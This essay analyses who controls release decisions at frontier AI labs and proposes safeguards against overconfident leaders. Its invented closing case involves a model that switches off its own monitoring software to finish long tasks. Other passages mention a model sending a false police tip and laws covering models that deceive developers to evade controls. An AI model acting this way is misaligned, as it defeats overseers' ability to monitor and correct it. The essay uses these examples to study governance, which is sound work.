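Founders' votes usually depend at least partly on how many shares they own. Suppose another company has 100 shares. Its founders hold 10 shares with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founders have 100 votes and the others have 90, so the founders control about 53%. If they sell half their shares and the buyers get only one vote per share, the founders have 50 votes against 95, or about 34%, and lose control. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, could sell or give away all their ordinary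 shares and still have 50.1% of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

Dario Amodei shares this vote with his co-founders, so his position is weaker than Zuckerberg's at Meta. How much weaker depends on how the seven founders settle disagreements. His sister Daniela, a co-founder and the company's president, chairs the board. Separating the roles of chair and chief executive is supposed to let someone else control the agenda. Her appointment formally separates the roles, but she may not be the person most likely to question her brother.

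The founders lose control if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share, so at least five of the seven would have to leave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust would then run Anthropic.

### Who would win a dispute at Anthropic

It is unclear whether the board has to approve a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement for board approval in the prospectus. The version of Anthropic's safety framework quoted earlier left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2024 version, before deploying a model at a new danger threshold, they had to send the board and the trust their decision and the reports behind it. That gave the directors a chance to object but did not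 require their consent.

The directors could still intervene, because Delaware law gives a company's board general authority over its business. Amodei might want to release a model that the four directors chosen by the trust thought was too dangerous. If the board decides by an ordinary majority, those four could order a delay and dismiss him if he refused. The founders couldn't vote them out, because only the trust can remove them.

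However, the founders might be able to bypass the trust. It has no end date, but other parties can change its powers. Anthropic's original design let a large enough supermajority of shareholders do so without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic has created a separate class of shares for employees other than the founders. This class pays nothing and carries votes only on limited matters. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because several parties have to agree.

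If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could decide a serious dispute between the founders and the trust. They would have a vote, whereas OpenAI's employees in 2023 could only sign a letter and threaten to leave. Employees who admired Amodei, or whose shares would gain value from a release, might help him defeat the trust. But employees might also be the best-informed people in the dispute, and a leader who wanted to release a model that most of them considered dangerous would probably lose their support.

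The trustees' independence is also uncertain. They elect their own successors, but the founders helped choose the first ones. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on how independent the trustees are, and he called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks competent at corporate governance but not at AI safety. Trustees who can't assess a model themselves have to rely on the directors they appoint, who rely largely on management.

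The trust has used its power to appoint directors, choosing Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. But appointing a respected executive whom the founders also like does not test the trust's independence. There is no public evidence that the trust has removed a director, opposed a release or made Amodei do anything he did not want to. Anthropic describes a gentler role in its announcements, one of which says that the trust selects directors and advises the board and leadership on how to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks.

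### Musk, Zuckerberg and Hassabis

Musk's AI lab, xAI, has been part of his rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. Before the merger, he held nearly four-fifths of SpaceX's votes and just over two-fifths of its shares. The merger may have changed these figures, but he also controlled xAI, so his position is unlikely to be much weaker. Because he can decide almost any shareholder vote, directors who tried to dismiss him would probably lose their seats. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's risk thresholds to a release decision, so there may be no formal decision for anyone to challenge.

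xAI has already shown how easily a controlled company can drop a safeguard. It began as a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's business and Anthropic, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status the year before. Musk was at the time suing OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its mission.

Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chairman of Meta. His special shares carry ten votes each, which gives him about three-fifths of the votes although he owns only around an eighth of the company. He can therefore choose the directors whose votes would be needed to remove him. In 2019 his votes defeated a proposal for an independent chair, although outside shareholders cast roughly two-thirds of their votes for it. Meta's Oversight Board can overturn the company's decisions about individual posts, but not its decisions to release AI models.

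Hassabis has much less formal power than the other leaders. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, so he reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes. Google DeepMind's published safety framework requires a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of any model that has reached a dangerous capability level. Pichai or Alphabet's board could also stop a release, or dismiss Hassabis, without persuading any outside shareholder.

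A parent company that can restrain a reckless lab leader can also hurry a cautious one. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more independence from Google, including a separate legal structure that would have kept any single company from controlling their most powerful technology. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended those talks without agreeing. Hassabis would have to rely on persuasion to withhold a model that Pichai thought Google needed to keep up with OpenAI.

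Demis Hassabis's fame might help him in a dispute with Google. Dismissing a Nobel laureate would embarrass the company, and researchers who came to work for him could leave. The OpenAI staff revolt over Sam Altman's firing suggests losing staff would be the more serious threat. But Hassabis lacks the voting power that would let Musk or Zuckerberg ignore an objection.

### The case for and against founder control

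The best argument for founder control is that ordinary shareholders have little incentive to protect AI safety, since they bear little of the harm from an unsafe model. If Anthropic delayed an important release by six months, its share price might fall, and if the founders lacked voting control, investors could replace the directors and reverse the decision. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported from two people familiar with the plan that Anthropic designed the founders' votes to help insulate them from such pressure. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, suggests that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns.

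Events at OpenAI partly support this argument. The share sale and Microsoft's offer helped defeat a board that was supposed to ignore investors. But founder control would not have helped those directors. If Altman had held 50.1% of the votes for their seats, they probably could not have dismissed him, even for the five days he was out.

The same protection also shields a founder who is wrong. Popular AI objects that this protection concentrates authority in a small group whose judgement on safety and acceptable uses may shape Anthropic's models for years. Malmendier and Tate found that the share prices of award winners' companies did significantly worse than those of their matches only where managers were well protected from takeovers. A founder with a majority of the votes is safer from a takeover than any of those managers. The study did not measure safety, but its reason for concern applies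 there too, because praise can do more damage when nobody can remove the person who receives it.

Protection from investors also improves safety only if founders use it to accept lower profits. Anthropic's leaders were willing to give up money in their dispute with the Pentagon. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to speed up its own research. Founders who believe this will feel pressure to hurry even if no shareholder can vote against them.

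Founder control is therefore easier to defend where someone without a financial interest can still overrule the founders. Anthropic's trust might be able to do this, although nobody has tested it. Meta and xAI have no equivalent, so the argument that founder control protects the public there depends entirely on Zuckerberg and Musk wanting to protect it. Taking away their votes without creating a similar body would mostly give power to investors, who may want faster releases than the founders do.

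The table shows who holds each power at the five labs, and what public evidence there is of its use.

| Lab | Who decides a release | Who can stop it | Who can remove the leader | Who can change the rules | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman or his designee | The Foundation's safety committee; the board | The company's directors, whom the Foundation can replace | Altman for the main safety framework, unless the board reverses him; changes to the Foundation's powers require notice to two attorneys general | The board dismissed Altman in 2023 but had to reinstate him; no known halt by the committee |
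| Anthropic | Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the version of the framework quoted earlier | A majority of the board | A majority of the board, four of whose seven members the trust elects | Several parties together; on Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees can overrule the trust | The trust has appointed directors; no known conflict with the founders |
| xAI | Musk, in practice | Nobody who is independent of Musk | Nobody without his consent, in practice | Musk | xAI gave up its public benefit status |
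| Meta | Zuckerberg, in practice | Nobody who is independent of Zuckerberg | Nobody without his consent, in practice | Zuckerberg | His votes defeated a proposal for an independent chair |
| Google DeepMind | Google's internal governance bodies, for models at a dangerous capability level | Pichai; Alphabet's board | Pichai; Alphabet's board | Google and Alphabet | Google refused DeepMind more independence |

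## Choosing safeguards against a celebrated leader's misjudgment

A director with the power to stop a release may still let a dangerous model through if the warning comes too late or if the director hears only the leader's account of it. The lab therefore needs other safeguards as well, and they have to match the ways fame can affect a decision, because a measure that blocks one may do nothing about another. For example, an anonymous reporting line won't help if the leader already hears the warnings but doesn't believe them.

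Nobody appears to have tested these safeguards on famous AI lab leaders. The evidence for them comes from ordinary companies, accidents in other industries, and the labs' short experience with their own rules.

### Thresholds written in advance

The simplest protection against overconfidence is a written release threshold, set before testing begins, that specifies which results would stop a release. A leader who then receives a year of flattering coverage may feel sure that the model is safe even if it fails the test, but would have to break or change the rule to release it.

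The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows how hard it is to defend a limit proposed at the last minute. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, because they feared the rockets' rubber seals would fail in the cold. A NASA manager objected that the eve of a launch was a bad time to invent new launch criteria. The company's managers then overruled their engineers, the shuttle took off at 36°F, and all seven people aboard died.

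A threshold may delay a harmless model or miss a danger that nobody foresaw, so a lab needs some way to change it, but a leader can use the same procedure to escape it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets it if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause rather than, say, more computing power. This threshold is fairly precise, but someone still has to judge what counts as overall progress and whether AI is plausibly the cause.

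Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates since the previous report to this threshold and to one for biological and chemical weapons. The new versions may well be better, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects labs to change the thresholds they cross. A lab that loosens a threshold after seeing a model's results is probably fitting the rule to the model, so the date of a change is a useful clue. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) gives a large developer 30 days to publish and justify any important change to its safety framework.

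### What an outside estimate can catch

A leader surrounded by admirers is poorly placed to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. Outside reviewers hear less of the praise and have less to lose by disagreeing.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

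METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was by then improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

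Cotra, whose colleagues at METR did the study, read it as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

METR did not examine whether Dario Amodei's fame affected the wording of the August report. Any company just below a threshold has a reason to stress that it is below it. But METR could question the public wording only because Anthropic had let it read the private version.

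Outside review can also lead a lab to revise its work. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. METR then published an updated review, anticipating Anthropic's changes to the report.

A review's value depends on its terms. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from the labs, although it accepts free use of their models. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions in the November work. But Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could tell readers about the redactions, but they still had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

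The terms had been worse for a smaller review in October, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it removed nothing. Reviewers whose work can be vetoed may soften their criticism without being asked.

Thorough reviews are also slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the November study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. That is reasonable for a yearly check but too slow for a release due in ten days, unless the reviewers have already started. Warning signs include a lab that replaces its reviewers after they criticise it, and reviewers who can't tell readers what the lab withheld.

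### Reporting what a leader would rather hide

If a leader classes an incident as minor to protect their own image, outside reviewers can miss it. A legal duty to report incidents leaves the leader less choice. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

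However, a leader could obey the law and still keep most near misses quiet, because the lab decides first whether an event qualifies and the definition is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries caused by unauthorised access to a model or loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which may be only property damage. An event that causes no harm qualifies only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The false tip an Anthropic model sent to a police website would probably not qualify.

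Regular reports can reveal failures that fall short of this definition. Anthropic's August report disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for some users from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the report. The public learned of the problem about four months after it ended, which is slow, but might never have learned of it without the report.

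Aviation has a good way to reduce the fear of blame. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. AI labs could report near misses to a similar body that studies them but can't punish anyone. The drawback is that some careless people would be treated leniently.

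If a leader hides a problem, an employee may be the only person able to reveal it. SB 53 protects staff who report violations of the act, including misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failures to follow the lab's own framework. That protection also strengthens a written safety threshold, because an employee who sees the leader ignore it can tell the state attorney general. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and tell the board every quarter what staff have reported.

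LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps in the act. It does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although labs often use both for safety testing. It protects only some employees when they report a catastrophic risk that doesn't involve breaking a law. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". A whistleblower can also sue for damages.

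Chen and colleagues found that the link between overconfident executives and injuries was weaker where unions were strong, which is consistent with the idea that protected workers restrain their leaders. But whistleblowers can be wrong, so a reporting channel needs someone with the time to investigate their claims. Ilya Sutskever's memo about Altman, for example, relied heavily on accounts he had not checked. A board should also worry if staff at a large lab report no concerns for several quarters in a row. Perhaps nothing is wrong, but staff may not trust the channel. The directors could find out through exit interviews or an anonymous survey.

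### A board that can find out for itself

A warning is of little use if the directors who receive it defer to the leader. A chair who is not the chief executive can put a safety report first on the agenda and call on the people who disagree. Hayward and Hambrick's findings on less vigilant boards are consistent with this, but they come from comparing different companies, so they don't show that splitting the two jobs would change any particular board.

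Splitting the jobs of chair and chief executive has few drawbacks, apart from some confusion over who speaks for the company. It fails when the chair is a friend or relative of the chief executive, or owes them the seat. One sign of failure is that the directors never meet without the chief executive.

Directors also need their own sources of information, which OpenAI's board lacked in 2023. A safety committee could hire a few technical staff whom only the committee can pay or dismiss, and give them direct access to test results and incident records. Good engineers are expensive, and some would hope to work at the lab later, which might make them reluctant to criticize it. The arrangement isn't working if every document the directors read still comes through the chief executive's office.

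An independent veto goes further, because the leader can't simply ignore it. The space shuttle programme is again the closest precedent. After Columbia broke up in 2003, killing another seven people, the investigators recommended an independent technical authority with control over safety requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. By the same reasoning, the people who hold a veto at an AI lab should have no bonus or shares that depend on a launch.

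The main drawback of a veto is delay, some of it unnecessary. People blame a committee for an accident it allowed but seldom for a benefit it postponed, so the committee may be too cautious. A delay can even reduce safety if customers keep using an older model with worse safeguards. A veto can also be too weak, which is hard to see from outside. If a committee has never used its veto, management may be fixing problems in advance, or the committee may be afraid to say no. Timing is a better sign, because a lab that has already announced the launch date when it sends the committee the safety report expects approval.

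### Making it easier to slow down

Role pressure is harder to block, because it comes from the audience. A lab can reduce it by using several public spokespeople, so that a pause doesn't look like one famous person's failure of nerve. The head of safety, for example, could announce both releases and delays. The idea follows from Lovelace and colleagues' theory, but nobody seems to have tested it. The lab would lose some of the publicity that helps it recruit staff and raise money, and journalists may still want to interview only the leader. An assessor could check whether the leader's share of the lab's coverage falls over a year or two.

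Pay is easier for a board to change. Stock options have been linked to workplace violations, and pollution rose more where award winners held more of their pay in shares. These findings suggest that tying rewards to the share price makes harm more likely. A board could abolish bonuses for meeting a launch date, pay for completed safety work instead, and hold back part of the money for three years in case problems appear. It should not pay for delay itself, because that would reward slow work.

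This plan would do little to restrain a founder. A founder who owns $5 billion of shares gains $50 million from a 1% rise in the share price, far more than most bonuses. The plan should work better on the managers who set deadlines and decide which tests to skip. It is failing if staff who asked for more time get worse reviews than those who met the deadline.

### What to do after an award

Malmendier and Tate advise boards to monitor chief executives more closely after they win awards. Their accounting results give this advice some support. At companies with few takeover protections, awards had no significant effect on how often profits matched analysts' forecasts to the cent. At the most protected companies, such matches became significantly more common after a first award, though results for later awards were uneven.

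A lab could turn this advice into a procedure that starts automatically, so that no director has to suggest that a popular colleague needs watching. The trigger could be any national or international honour, or a month with more than twice the usual number of favourable articles about the leader.

1. Within 30 days, the independent directors meet without the leader and list every release, safety test and framework change planned for the next year.
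2. For three years, the period over which winners' companies did worse, any looser threshold or skipped test needs those directors' approval.
3. Every quarter, the head of safety meets them privately and says which requests for time, staff or computing power the leader refused.
4. Every six months, the directors' own staff compare testing times and incident classifications with those from the year before the award.
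5. The directors approve any new book, outside board seat or long publicity tour, and wait a year before considering a pay rise linked to the award.

The last step is mainly meant to limit distraction. Malmendier and Tate cite governance guidelines that treat five or more outside boards as too many, but the leader of a frontier lab can probably handle far fewer.

The procedure would take each director perhaps a few days a year. It might also offend a leader who has done nothing wrong, which is another reason to make it automatic. It will fail if it becomes a ritual, and the sign of that is minutes that never record a request for more information. Rival labs should consider a shorter version, because in Cho and Choi's study it was the winner's competitors who took more risk.

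### What the law adds

A board could adopt all the measures described so far voluntarily, but state laws now require some of them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a law that creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. Developers will have to disclose safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that enforcement starts in January 2027.

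Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, goes furthest. It is the only one of the three laws to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors must be competent and pass a check for conflicts of interest. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

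| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | None | Yes, with access to a state hotline |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

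The gap in whistleblower protection in New York's act matters less than it seems. LawAI points out that the state's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and protects people who report a serious danger, even if it threatens only one person.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law left them out. Illinois's audits start two years earlier than California's would have, so Illinois may struggle to find enough qualified auditors.

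These laws mostly make labs publish their promises and keep them, but don't set how strict the promises should be. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the act's requirements for its safety framework. A lab with a weak framework could therefore pass. SB 53 also exempts misleading statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The law should therefore catch a leader who hides a problem to protect their image more easily than one who sincerely believes the problem is small.

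The fines are small too. If a month's head start over a rival is worth $100 million, a $1 million fine will not change many decisions. Some people therefore want the leaders themselves to be liable. Tsetis (2026), who co-founded a hair supplement company and has invested in both Anthropic and xAI, argues for this in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*. He says his own legal exposure made him look for dangers that weren't on any checklist and made sure problems reached him early. In September 2026, the leaders of several large AI companies signed a White House accord that promised independent audits and board oversight of safety, but it is voluntary.

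Tsetis wants penalties for leaders who release a model they know poses serious risks, underfund or ignore their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

Holding leaders liable for risks they know about could encourage them not to find out. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring the leader to read and sign the safety team's full report before a release, much as American chief executives must already certify their companies' accounts. They would also have to stop the lab from paying the leader's damages. Even then, personal liability would probably be better at deterring concealment than at deterring overconfidence.

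### Ten days or six weeks

The people and numbers in this case are invented. A lab's chief executive has just won a national award. In early tests, the lab's new model sometimes switched off the software that monitors it to finish a long task. Engineers believe they have fixed this. The lab's written threshold allows a release only when the lab is 95% confident that the model would switch off the monitoring software in fewer than 1% of long tasks.

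The lab needs 299 passes in a row to be 95% confident that the fixed model fails less than 1% of the time, because a model that failed exactly 1% of the time would pass 299 straight tests only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). People have to check each result by hand and can manage 50 a week, so the safety team asks for six weeks. The chief executive wants to release the model in ten days, before a rival's launch. The lab expects each day of delay to cost $5 million, so the extra 32 days would cost $160 million.

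The team can finish about 70 tests in ten days. A model that failed 2% of the time, twice the limit, would pass all 70 about a quarter of the time (0.98⁷⁰ ≈ 0.24), though a confident leader would find 70 straight passes impressive. The same model would pass 299 tests in a row only about once in 400 attempts.

Suppose the leader controls the board. The chief executive chairs it, and the chief executive's staff write its papers. The directors read that engineers have fixed the fault and that the model has passed every test since. Both statements are true, but the papers omit facts the directors need: how many tests the threshold requires, how many the team has done, and that the team has asked for six weeks. The directors don't object, and the lab releases the model on day ten.

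If a director asked about the threshold, the chief executive could propose raising the limit from 1% to 5%, which the lab could meet with only 59 passes in a row. Under SB 53, the lab would have to summarise its risk assessments by release, but it could wait up to 30 days to publish and justify the new limit. An employee could report the problem through the internal channel, but the quarterly summary might not reach the directors until after the release. Investors would have little reason to object to an early launch.

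In the version with an independent veto, a committee of three directors can stop the release. The safety team sends its report to the committee and the chief executive at the same time. The committee also asks for the test records, any dissent within the team and an honest estimate of what the delay would cost, and it refuses the ten-day plan.

The chief executive offers to wait three weeks instead, but 150 passes in a row would support a limit of only 2%, not 1%. A committee without its own technical staff to point this out might accept the offer as a fair compromise.

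The committee could also be forced to back down, as OpenAI's board was. Suppose employees plan to sell shares next month, investors have made a $2 billion payment conditional on the launch, and a large partner offers to hire anyone who leaves. Even if the committee has the power to stop the release, it can't order people to stay. It would have a better chance if it had already chosen an interim leader, explained its reasons to staff on the first day, and the lab had kept share sales and funding separate from launch dates. The rules must also cover internal use and previews for selected customers, or the chief executive could put the model into use without formally releasing it.

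**A veto and outside review.** A committee with a veto still depends on the lab's tests, which may be too easy. In this version, outside reviewers have worked with the lab for months and begin their own tests immediately. They need the model, complete records of failed and successful runs, and the right to publish their conclusions and describe anything the lab withholds. The lab's team and the reviewers can each check 50 tasks a week, so together they could finish 300 in three weeks instead of six.

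In the second week, the reviewers find one failure on a harder task. The lab now needs 473 tests in total to reach the same confidence, which takes the two teams just under five weeks. If the engineers change the model again, the count starts over. The release is later than the chief executive wanted but could still be earlier than the safety team asked for. Investors would also find it harder to dismiss the committee as timid.

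Funders could still threaten to withhold money, and staff could still threaten to leave. The lab could also cut off the reviewers' access or redact details of the failure, and employees would then have to decide whom to believe without seeing the evidence. A contract that guarantees access until the review ends would help, but the reviewers would have to sign it before the dispute began.

### A checklist, in order

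A director can work through these steps in sequence. A regulator, investor or journalist can ask which of them a lab has completed.

1. Establish who can stop a release against the leader's wishes, and whether that power covers internal use and previews. If nobody can, create an independent veto first.
2. Write the release thresholds, including the number of tests, before the model is ready. Let the veto holders approve any later change.
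3. Send the safety team's report to the veto holders unedited, and give them their own technical staff.
4. Protect contractors and outside evaluators by contract if the law does not, and record near misses as well as accidents.
5. Hire outside reviewers before setting a launch date, and guarantee that they can publish their conclusions.
6. Plan for a revolt by choosing an interim leader and keeping share sales, funding and computing supply independent of the launch.
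7. Separate the chair from the chief executive, and end bonuses for meeting launch dates.
8. Adopt the procedure for awards, and share public appearances among several people.

The first seven steps are worth taking even if celebrity has no effect. Competition, money or sincere belief could lead an unknown chief executive to make the same mistake, and the same safeguards would catch it. Only the last step depends on fame. The award procedure takes so little effort that the present evidence justifies it, and it would uncover some ordinary problems too. The case for sharing public appearances is the weakest, so a lab that needs its leader's fame to raise money could reasonably leave that until last.
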